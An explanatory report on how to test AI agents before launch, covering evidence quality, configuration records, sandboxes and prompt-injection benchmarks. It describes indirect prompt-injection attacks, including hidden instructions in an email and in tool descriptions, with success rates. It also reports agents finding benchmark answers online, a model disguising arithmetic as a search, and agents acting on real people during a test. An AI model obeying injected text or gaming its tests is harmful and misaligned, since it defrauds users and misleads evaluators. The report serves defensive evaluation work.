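# Evidence standards for testing AI agents before launch

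## What is an AI agent tested for before it goes live?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Developers build one by adding software that treats some of the model's output as commands. When the model writes a request to search a database or send an email, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. This loop repeats until the task is done. Mistakes can be more harmful when a model can act. For example, a company may never recover a payment that its agent sends to a stranger. So before an agent acts for real users, somebody has to decide whether to allow it, usually on the basis of tests.

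Take an online shop that wants an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads incoming emails, looks up customers' accounts and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model receives the email along with the shop's instructions, requests the order record, requests a $30 refund and writes a reply. Most of what determines whether this goes well lies outside the model. The deployed pipeline is everything that runs in real use, and for the shop it includes:

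- the model, which the shop probably rents from an AI company
- the instructions, a standing text that sets out the refund policy
- the tools: functions for reading email, looking up accounts and paying refunds
- the permissions, such as a $50 limit on any refund the agent issues alone
- the memory, meaning whatever the agent keeps from earlier conversations
- the data sources, here the emails, order records and help pages
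- the filters, for instance a program that stops any reply containing a card number
- the approval steps, where a member of staff must agree before a larger refund goes out

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, and replacing only the model usually takes extra engineering. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported on a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. About 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap had taken at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change of model, and only 13% described it as almost no effort. Engineers evidently design the other parts of a pipeline around how a particular model behaves.

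### Three decisions to go live

A go-live decision lets an agent act in real use or widens what it may do. The shop's agent depends on several such decisions, made by different people who know different things.

When an AI laboratory decides to release a model, it doesn't yet know that a shop will connect the model to a refund tool. It therefore has to test with stand-in tools and look for dangers that would matter whoever used the model. Months later, the shop decides to launch its agent. It knows its own refund policy, customers and permissions and can test them together, though it usually has no say in how the laboratory trained the model.

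Then, if the first weeks go well, the shop widens the agent's permissions. It might raise the limit from $50 to $500, or drop the approval step because staff were agreeing to everything anyway. This decision is easy to overlook because there is no new product or launch meeting. But tests of an agent that could lose $50 at a time, with a person checking larger payments, don't cover an agent that can lose $500 with nobody checking.

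### What the tests measure

Task-success tests measure whether the agent does its job, which for the shop means sending the right refund to the right customer. Policy-compliance tests check whether it follows the rules while doing that job, for example by opening only the account of the customer who wrote in. Attack-resistance tests expose the agent to hostile material and check whether it does what the attacker wanted. Dangerous-capability tests, which are mainly the responsibility of laboratories, measure how much serious harm a model could do for someone trying to misuse it, for instance by breaking into computer networks.

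A policy test can be quite simple to build. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, describes one that checks whether an agent oversteps its authority. The tester gives the agent one narrow task, such as summarising a contract in a particular folder, and fills neighbouring folders with invented records that the task does not cover. Misleading file names and ambiguous instructions give the agent reasons to look outside the folder. The agent passes if it asks for approval before doing so. The shop could run a similar test using a complaint that mentions a second customer by name.

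Some tests fall between these kinds. AgentHarm is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of openly malicious jobs in areas such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as recording whether an agent refuses such a request or completes the harmful task. This mostly measures willingness, so an agent could refuse every task and still have a dangerous capability that somebody might bring out by other means.

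Improving one score can also worsen another. An agent that never issues refunds will break no refund rules and fall for no refund fraud, but it will also fail customers who are owed refunds. *StepGuard*, a paper about guard models that check an agent's actions before they run, therefore measures both how often attacks succeed and how much ordinary work still gets done. A shop that sees only the attack success rate can't tell whether an agent is secure or just does very little.

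### Indirect prompt injection

Of the four kinds, attack resistance needs the most explanation because the typical attack on agents, indirect prompt injection, has no close equivalent in the testing of ordinary chatbots. In this attack, also called agent hijacking, an attacker places hostile instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It differs from a direct attack, in which the user types the hostile instructions.

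Suppose the email about the broken kettle contains another paragraph, in white type on a white background. It looks like a notice from the shop's finance department, with an instruction to refund $40 to an outside account. Staff wouldn't see it, but the model receives it as text like any other. Agents are vulnerable to this because of how developers build them, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at the standards institute NIST. Developers generally combine their own trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, and nothing in that input reliably separates the shop's instructions from a stranger's.

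The agent can't ignore every instruction in its emails, either. A customer who writes "please send the replacement to my work address" is giving an instruction that the shop wants the agent to follow. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that *StepGuard* also uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties, partly because a defence that throws out everything resembling a command will make the agent fail at ordinary work.

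Other parts of the pipeline can stop an attack that has tricked the model. If the refund tool can pay only the card used to buy the kettle, the $40 never reaches the outside account, whatever the model outputs.

The usual measure here is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers send the shop's agent 200 hostile emails and 30 of them end with money in the wrong account, the rate is 15%. The rate means little without a description of the attacks. It is also an average, and CAISI warns that averages can combine attacks with very different consequences, such as a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of a user's files.

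### How AgentDojo stages an attack

The most common test environment in this field is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging app Slack. In each, the agent has tools that read and change a small artificial environment.

Every security test in AgentDojo pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is legitimate, such as summarising the unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The injection task is what the attacker wants done, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The user gives the agent only the user task. The attack text sits at an injection point, a slot in an email or file where text from strangers would naturally appear, and the agent reads it while using its tools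 to do the user task.

When the run ends, a short program checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. A run has four possible outcomes, because the agent may or may not finish the user's task and may or may not carry out the attacker's. The worst outcome for the shop would be for the agent to do both, because the customer would get a polite reply and a correct refund, the attacker would also get paid, and nobody would notice anything odd.

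*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task directly, as if the user had asked for it. Without this check, an agent that was unable to make bank transfers would look safe against an attacker who tried to get it to make one.

AgentDojo's original release had 97 user tasks, which combined with the injection tasks to make 629 security cases, and the 2026 paper reports more than 900 combinations. Even a large set of cases may not cover the harms that matter most. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and then wrote injection tasks for three risks it had not addressed: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out user data in bulk, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. They tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then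 among the best-performing models on AgentDojo, and frequently got it to follow the malicious instructions in all three areas. A shop that relied on the standard set would not have tested its agent for those risks or on refunds, which the set doesn't include.

### How often agents pass and then fail

Agents that pass a company's tests can still fail in front of customers. The most direct figures for 2026 come from a series of surveys by the technology news outlet VentureBeat. *The agent evaluation gap*, which reports the June survey, drew on 157 respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that in the past 12 months their organisation had deployed an agent or other language-model feature that passed its internal evaluations and then caused a customer-facing failure, such as a wrong output, a broken workflow or another lapse in quality. A quarter had seen this more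 than once. Another 36% reported no such failure, 6% did not track causes closely enough to know, and 8% ran no tests before launch. Among the organisations that do test, the share reporting a failure is about 54%.

Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports the July results. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports the August results, and Kota reports some figures from October. The surveys also covered a go-live decision that widens what an agent may do: whether to let it put changes to code or systems into production (live use) based on automated test results, without human review.

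| 2026 survey | Respondents | Passed tests, later failed | Changes without human review | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 157 | 50% of all respondents | 66% of all respondents allow them or are building towards it | VentureBeat |
| July | 108 | 49% of respondents | 75% of those deploying autonomous agents allow them or are building towards it | Renascence, Plumb |
| August | 140 | 61% of those that test | 56% of those deploying autonomous agents allow them or are building towards it | Plumb |
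| October | Kota gives no number | 42% of those that test; about half of these failures reached customers | 24% of respondents already allow them | Kota |

According to Kota's summary of the surveys, roughly 42% to 52% of enterprises that test before launch had shipped something that passed testing and later failed in production. That range is too narrow, since the August figure was 61%. The October figure of 42% also isn't comparable with the June figure, because it includes failures that slipped past testing whether or not a customer encountered them.

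The 56% in August includes companies that didn't yet let agents change live systems unsupervised. Of the organisations deploying autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it within a year. The combined figure was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%. The drop doesn't seem to be explained by August's larger share of final decision-makers on AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July), because the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Plumb interprets the drop as a real shift within the surveyed organisations, but the two surveys had separate groups of respondents, so they can't show that any particular company changed its mind.

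With a random sample of 157, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. These respondents all chose to take part, which adds an error that nobody can calculate. A manager whose agent has just made an embarrassing mistake may be more willing than most to answer a survey about agent reliability, or may prefer not to discuss it. VentureBeat calls the June results a directional signal and says they skew towards mid-sized companies.

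Dozens of respondents in a single survey reported that an agent had failed after passing its tests. Their answers don't give a failure rate for agents, because an organisation that launched 50 features and had trouble with one counts the same as an organisation whose only agent failed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that half of agents that pass their tests go on to fail. The answers also don't distinguish between easy and demanding tests. A refund agent counts as having passed whether it handled 20 polite emails in a staged demonstration, under conditions chosen to make failure unlikely, or withstood a month of determined attempts to defraud it.

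## When does a test count as evidence rather than a demonstration?

Passing a test is evidence that an agent is fit for its job only to the extent that an unfit agent would probably have failed. An agent is fit if it is good enough to do whatever the launch decision would allow, such as paying refunds of up to $50 without supervision. Passing a test of 20 polite emails about broken kettles is therefore poor evidence, because an agent that obeys hidden instructions or misapplies the refund policy to unusual orders would probably also handle all 20 correctly.

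The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports the claim that an agent is fit. It is the probability that a fit agent passes divided by the probability that an unfit agent passes. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of agent pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence of fitness. The higher the ratio, the more a pass should raise confidence in the agent.

Suppose that one in five of the agents that reach this stage is unfit. Fit agents always get through a staged demonstration, and unfit ones get through it 95% of the time. On a more demanding test, 90% of fit agents pass and only 10% of unfit ones do. For 1,000 agents, the results would be:

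| | Staged demonstration | Demanding test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit agents that pass, out of 800 | 800 | 720 |
| Unfit agents that pass, out of 200 | 190 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.05 | 9 |
| Chance that an agent that passed is unfit | about 19% | about 3% |

A successful demonstration therefore lowers the chance that an agent is unfit from 20% to about 19%, while passing the demanding test lowers it to about 3%. The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the agent is fit start at 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. Passing the demanding test raises them to 36 to 1, or one chance in 37 that the agent is unfit.

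Eighty fit agents fail the demanding test. They are almost a third of the 260 failures, so a company should investigate a failure before it abandons the agent. A company that cared only about never rejecting a fit agent would prefer the demonstration.

Repeating the demonstration adds little evidence. It would take 43 successful demonstrations to match one pass on the demanding test, and only if each gave an unfit agent a fresh chance to fail. Repeats of a rehearsed scenario don't do that, because an agent that passed once will most likely pass again.

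Evaluators rarely know figures like the 95% and 10% used here. They can get some idea of them by running the test on a system known to be vulnerable (a positive control). They can also list the flaws that would make the agent unfit and, for each one, look for a test case that an agent with that flaw would fail. If there is no such case, passing the test is no evidence that the agent lacks that flaw.

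### Severe testing

A claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have found flaws in it, had there been any. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, builds a general account of evidence on this idea, which comes from Karl Popper. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires both that the results agree with the claim and that the claim would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A staged demonstration meets only the first requirement. This can be true even of a demonstration run in good faith, because Mayo doesn't think a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough to make a test severe.

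A claim can also be probable but poorly tested. If only one agent in 100 were unfit, an agent that passed a demonstration would have about a 99% chance of being fit, almost the same as before the demonstration. Launching it might be reasonable, but because of the good record of similar agents rather than the demonstration.

Mayo argues that the likelihood ratio is an incomplete measure of evidence. Many statisticians hold that it contains everything the observed data can tell us about the hypotheses, but Mayo objects that the ratio is the same whether or not the researcher went looking for a hypothesis to fit the data. The ratio also compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought to include. Observing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests whether the true figure is 90% or 30%.

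Both objections apply to agents, and evaluators can meet them by defining the terms of the ratio carefully. "Pass" has to mean a reported pass, after any choosing, retrying and discarding. "Unfit" has to cover every way of being unfit. Suppose that 100 of the 200 unfit agents get refund amounts wrong, the other 100 obey hidden instructions, and the shop tests only with ordinary emails. Five of the first group pass. The second group behaves just like the fit agents on ordinary emails, so 90 of them pass, along with 720 fit agents. Of the 815 agents that passed, 11% obey hidden instructions, compared with 10% before the test. An agent that passes is therefore slightly more likely to have that weakness, because the test mostly removed agents with a different problem.

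### How staging removes the chance of failure

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving itself from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In testimony that Reuters reported in January 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said the car had followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping. He said drivers had taken control during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while the team was trying to show it could park itself. According to Elluswamy, the video was meant to show what could be built, rather than what customers could use in 2016.

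The drive took place, but it didn't show viewers how a customer's car would perform on another road. The same methods work for an AI agent.

A presenter who picks the emails for a test can choose ones the agent handles well. Rehearsal can also make the agent look better than it is, even if somebody else picks the emails, because engineers adjust the agent's instructions until it handles those particular emails correctly. The remedy is to test on unseen cases, which nobody who built or tuned the agent has worked with.

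In 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on data that only the programme holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Even so, NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Test cases published online may not be new to an agent that can search the internet. NIST reviewed records of agents attempting the 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. An agent without the hacking skill could have passed the same way.

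**Discarded runs.** A language model's output varies, so an agent that fails a test may pass it on another try. An unfit agent passes the demanding test above 10% of the time. If the team can retry the test and report only a success, and the tries are independent, an unfit agent has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries. An agent reported as passing then has a 9% chance of being unfit. With 20 tries, the chance that it is unfit rises to 18%, which makes the test nearly as uninformative as the staged demonstration.

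A test report should include every run, even crashes and runs that somebody stopped early. Missing evidence shouldn't count in the agent's favour. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness score under which an agent can't get a positive verdict while evidence is missing on any required point. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software that calculates the score, but the rule makes sense whichever software a company uses.

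A report should give the number of attempts next to every count of successes, because "the agent resolved 40 complaints correctly" could mean 40 out of 40 or 40 out of 400. Mayo's 2018 book quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who traced the belief that statistics can prove anything to the habit of presenting only selected data.

A test is weaker evidence when the team chooses its criteria after seeing the results. Suppose a team records ten independent measures of performance and decides later which one matters. An unfit agent with a 10% chance of looking good on each measure has a 65% chance of looking good on at least one. Moving the pass mark after seeing the score can also let an unfit agent pass. The team should therefore fix the measure and the pass mark before the first run that counts.

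Some later changes are harmless. Mayo (2008) argues against a blanket ban on using the same data to form and support a claim, and proposes checking whether the procedure would have let a false claim through. Correcting a wrong answer key can be legitimate on this view. Researchers describe such a case in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to US draft guidance. Grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had made agents look overconfident when they were right. The researchers removed tasks with known errors for all the agents they compared. Looking for errors only where a favoured agent had lost points would have biased the comparison.

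Without a written claim, people can interpret a pass as proof of whatever they hoped to show. NIST observes that claims about what AI systems can do often don't match what the benchmark measured. Commercial motives make this worse. The European Commission (2025), summarising research, warns that using benchmarks as a showcase for customers may discourage thorough self-critique.

For the shop, a plan that deals with all of these problems could fit on one page:

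- **Claim:** the agent pays the correct refund, up to $50, to the card used for the purchase, even when an email contains hostile instructions.
- **Cases:** 300 complaints drawn at random from last month's inbox, which the engineers have not seen, and 100 hostile emails written by somebody outside the team.
- **Pass mark:** the correct refund in at least 97% of the ordinary complaints, and no payment to an outside account in any run.
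- **Reporting:** every run from the start of the test, with the reason for any that did not finish.

The numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how serious a mistake would be. When the plan is written matters as much as what it contains, because a plan written after the results can't rule out any of the choices described above.

### What one success can prove

One genuine success proves that a capability exists. If an agent breaks into a well-defended computer network once without help, it can do so, even if the testers chose the network and rehearsed for weeks. One successful attack likewise proves that a weakness exists. An attacker who sends 500 hostile emails to a shop's agent and gets paid once has shown that the agent can be robbed, even if the attacker never mentions the other 499 emails.

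No number of successes proves that an agent has no weaknesses. An agent that has handled 1,000 harmless emails may still be fooled by one it hasn't received yet. Successes can make it less likely that a weakness exists, or put a limit on how often the agent fails with emails of the kind tested. How much they reduce that likelihood depends on whether the 1,000 emails included anything that would have exposed such a weakness.

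Selective testing weakens evidence that an agent is reliable more than evidence that it has a dangerous capability. A laboratory looking for dangerous capabilities should want testers to pick the most promising scenario, retry and coach the model, because the claim is that the model can do something. A shop that wants to know whether its agent usually pays the right refund can't allow any of this. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time may fail on any given attempt. A recording of one success would look the same whether the rate was 70% or 99.9%.

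Demonstrations show what is possible. A shop that has never used an agent can learn from a ten-minute demonstration that software can read a complaint, find the order and pay a refund, which is reason enough to start a proper trial. Staff who watch may also notice things nobody thought to specify, such as the agent promising a delivery date. A failed demonstration is also very informative. In the example with 1,000 agents, all ten that failed were unfit.

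### Do fixed criteria stop testers from exploring?

Fixed criteria seem to have a serious drawback, because the worst failures are often ones nobody anticipated when writing the plan, and a tester allowed to run only the listed cases will miss them. Good testers follow hunches, and when an agent does something odd, they change the input to see what happens. CAISI found new ways to hijack an agent because its staff wrote attacks that were not in the standard set.

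The usual answer is to separate exploratory from confirmatory testing. In the exploratory phase, testers may try anything and change the cases, instructions and scoring as often as they like. They end up with a list of weaknesses, better test cases and a sensible idea of where to set the pass mark. Then they freeze the agent and the plan and run the confirmatory test on fresh cases, and only that result can support the claim.

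*Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells them to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. The network is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The guidance also accepts that evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust prompts from run to run, but says they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

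The separation is harder to maintain in practice. When an agent fails the confirmatory test, engineers study the failures, fix what they can and want to rerun the test. The cases they have studied are no longer unseen, so the second attempt needs new ones, and a small company may not have another 300 suitable complaints. With a launch date approaching, the engineers will be tempted to reuse the old set.

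Criteria fixed before a confirmatory test need to limit only what counts in the agent's favour, so testers can still report any unexpected harm they find. Suppose the agent pays every refund correctly but includes another customer's address in a reply, and the plan has no rule about addresses. The leak still counts, because one occurrence proves that the weakness exists. If the agent is instead unexpectedly good at calming angry customers, that is a reason to run a new test.

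### What the NIST draft asks of evaluators

The main US government guidance on these questions is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agent systems. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The draft's practices are voluntary and are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems.

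Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI wants evaluators to first document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. For each benchmark, they should record what it measures and whether that is what they care about or only a proxy for it. A score on AgentDojo would be a proxy for an agent's performance at the shop, because AgentDojo has no refund tasks. The draft also recommends that test procedures reflect real-world use, and that evaluators report uncertainty and keep their claims within the scope of the benchmark.

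These recommendations deal well with the missing written claim. But stating a test's purpose doesn't set a pass mark, so a company deciding whether to launch has to add one. The draft also covers only automated benchmarks, which Smith describes as less effective where tasks are subjective or changing, or where people take part. A refund process with staff approvals partly fits this description. The Princeton researchers want CAISI to go further and treat reliability as a separate purpose from capability. Evaluators would then have to say whether they are testing that an agent can do a task or that it does the task consistently.

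NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The NIST centre's news list doesn't include one, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. The international network's guidance, which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the draft in July.

NIST has meanwhile moved on to other drafts. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, which is closer to what the shop needs than a general benchmark. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. Comments on that draft are open until 22 February 2027, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

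## Does the test reproduce the conditions of real use?

A test that could have failed is evidence about the tested system, but the shop needs to know how the system that handles its customers' complaints will behave. The deployed pipeline may differ from the tested one, perhaps because an engineer edited the instructions after the test. Even if the pipelines are identical, the agent may behave differently in a test because something reveals that it is a test.

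### What a configuration record must fix

A configuration record lists everything in the pipeline that could affect the agent's behaviour, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild the system that took the test. Before launch, the team can check the live system against it. For the refund agent, the record would cover:

| Part | What to record | Example of a misleading mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
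| Model | exact version and settings | the test ran on last month's version |
| Instructions | the full text | an engineer later added "keep the customer happy" |
| Tools | the software version and the full description that the model reads | a delivery company reworded the description of its tracking tool |
| Permissions | which records each tool can open, and every spending limit | the test account could open only one customer's records |
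| Memory | what it contained at the start of each run | every test began with an empty memory, but the live agent keeps text from earlier emails |
| Filters and approvals | versions, thresholds and who approves what | staff switched off a slow filter after the test |
| Data | a dated copy of the orders, emails and help pages | the test database held ten tidy orders |

Such a record should give the model's dated identifier wherever the provider offers one, because everyday names are too vague. "GPT-4o", for example, covers several versions that OpenAI released at different times.

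Even a dated identifier doesn't guarantee constant behaviour, because a provider may change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without telling its customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four OpenAI releases. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions and changes in what people asked may each explain part of this. The shop can detect such shifts by periodically rerunning a fixed set of cases.

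Professional evaluators overlook differences in configuration too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from open-source software. CAISI had been running it with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, according to the centre's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting was preferred, and CAISI's staff discovered the difference only by reading transcripts (step-by-step logs of an agent's actions) posted by other evaluators.

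Simulated tools are often more reliable than real ones. A real payment service might send a refund but time out before confirming it, and an agent that tries again would then pay twice. Testing with a simulated service that always answers instantly can't reveal this weakness. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a test without them omits some of the situations most worth testing.

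An empty test database can hide an agent's faults or make a sound agent fail. An agent can't leak another customer's address if the database contains no other customers, and a sound agent can fail because the order it looks up doesn't exist.

### The same attack in two places

A team can test the right pipeline but miss a place where an attacker could insert instructions. Most tests of indirect prompt injection put the hostile text in a tool's output, such as the body of an email. But the model also reads a description of each tool, which explains what the tool does and how to call it. If the shop connects its agent to a delivery company's tracking tool, the delivery company writes that description, and anyone who breaks into the company's systems may be able to change it.

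Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much the location matters. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites of tasks, giving each agent a tool that the attacker controlled. They put identical attack text either in that tool's output or in its description. Everything else stayed the same, including the user's task and the check for success. These are the average attack success rates across the four suites for six of the models and for the whole group:

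| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| All 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 was much safer when the same text arrived in a tool description. A shop choosing between the two on the tool-output test alone would pick GPT-5.4 and miss this difference.

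Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two locations. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so a model's place in one ranking was almost no help in predicting its place in the other. The share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the workspace suite. The overall figure is uncertain because there were only 13 models, and the wider of the paper's two confidence intervals runs from 33% to 58%.

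For most models, though, testing tool outputs alone underestimated the risk only slightly. Sakib and colleagues measured how far the tool-output success rate fell below the higher of the two success rates in each suite. The median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points). Without those two models, it was 2.1 points.

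A team can't tell in advance whether its model is one of the exceptions. Results from other models in the same family helped predict the weaker location, but the researchers couldn't predict it for a family they hadn't tested. Direct trials worked better. When the researchers attacked five tasks in both locations and then used whichever had looked weaker, they recovered about 73% of the risk that a test of outputs alone would have missed.

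The location of the attack also changed which defences seemed to work. The researchers tested three defences on the banking suite, using three models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time when placed in tool outputs and 51.1% when placed in tool descriptions. Repeating the user's request to the model cut the first figure to 10.4% but didn't reduce the second, which was 54.6%. Marking off outside text with special delimiters did little in either place. A filter that withholds tools from the model stopped every attack, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

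The experiment covers two locations and essentially one style of attack text. In a smaller trial outside AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 kept their opposite weaknesses, but Llama-3.3-70B switched to being more vulnerable through descriptions. The weaker location seems to depend on the setup as well as the model, so the shop has good reason to test its own pipeline everywhere an outsider could insert text.

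### Sandboxes, copied data and shadow running

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the pipeline in which nothing the agent does should affect the outside world. It suits attack tests well because the agent can pay the attacker with pretend money, and the testers can reset everything and try again. Sandbox tests can show that a weakness exists, but not how often real customers would trigger it, and an agent that copes with invented orders may still struggle with real ones. Testers also need to check that the isolation works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test with open internet access in July 2026.

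Filling the sandbox with copied production data makes it more realistic. Last month's inbox contains misspellings, long forwarded threads and customers with three accounts, which few testers would think to invent. But customers wrote those messages to human staff, and they may write differently once they know that software decides on refunds. Copied conversations are also hard to continue, because if the agent asks for a photo of the kettle where the employee asked for a receipt, the copy contains no reply. The shop also has to protect its customers' privacy, but replacing every name with "Customer 1" would make the data look like a test.

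In shadow running, the agent receives live inputs, but software blocks its actions. The shop's staff answer complaints as usual, and the team compares their decisions with what the agent would have done. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version where the agent uses production-like tools, but any irreversible action goes to a human approver or to a stand-in that does nothing. The evaluators then compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in ordinary tests. Shadow running can show how the agent handles today's complaints and the shop's real records without paying anyone by mistake.

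A test that hides the agent's replies from customers can't show what would have happened next, such as a customer arguing with a reply or exploiting it. Blocking the agent's actions also causes inconsistencies. If the test software falsely reports that a refund went through, the order record will still show the refund as unpaid, and an agent that checks the record may try to issue it again. The software has to block more than payments, since a request to an outside website could contain a customer's data.

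Rare attacks may not turn up in a shadow run. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, a run of 2,000 emails has only about an 18% chance of including one. A shop therefore still needs to test attacks in the sandbox, even after a month of shadow running without a bad decision.

### Tests built from production conversations

AI laboratories can draw on far more real usage than a shop can. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses it to forecast a new model's behaviour. They take de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then flags misbehaviour in the replies, and the rate of misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access to the data can see whether the forecast was right.

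OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the results from real use. The median error across the releases studied was 1.5-fold. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would have been about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

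The forecasts were also better than OpenAI's existing tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. When the rate changed by at least half and both gave a prediction, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

A much cruder method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, forecast about as well overall as the simulation because many rates had barely changed. But the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates did change, which are the cases in which a laboratory most needs a warning.

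The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Large errors remained even though the model and conversations now matched real use, so the errors must have come from the test environment. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. With a perfectly matched environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

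Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with a coding agent. A second language model simulated the tools, and a judging model compared simulated sessions with real ones. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Much of a simulated tool's realism therefore comes from the data behind it, so a shop can make its stand-in tools more realistic by loading them with real order histories and error messages.

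OpenAI says these tests can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that they complement attack testing rather than replace it. The ChatGPT sample also left out business accounts and traffic from customers' own software, which would include the shop's refund agent. An accurate forecast for ChatGPT users therefore doesn't show how the model would behave in the shop's agent.

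Laboratories can also build tests from real failures. OpenAI did this after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause the model's internal deployment. It argues that tests should match the mix and length of the tasks agents do in real use. According to OpenAI, improvement on the new tests was followed by safer behaviour in production, which is better evidence for a test than how realistic it looks.

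### Agents that recognise a test

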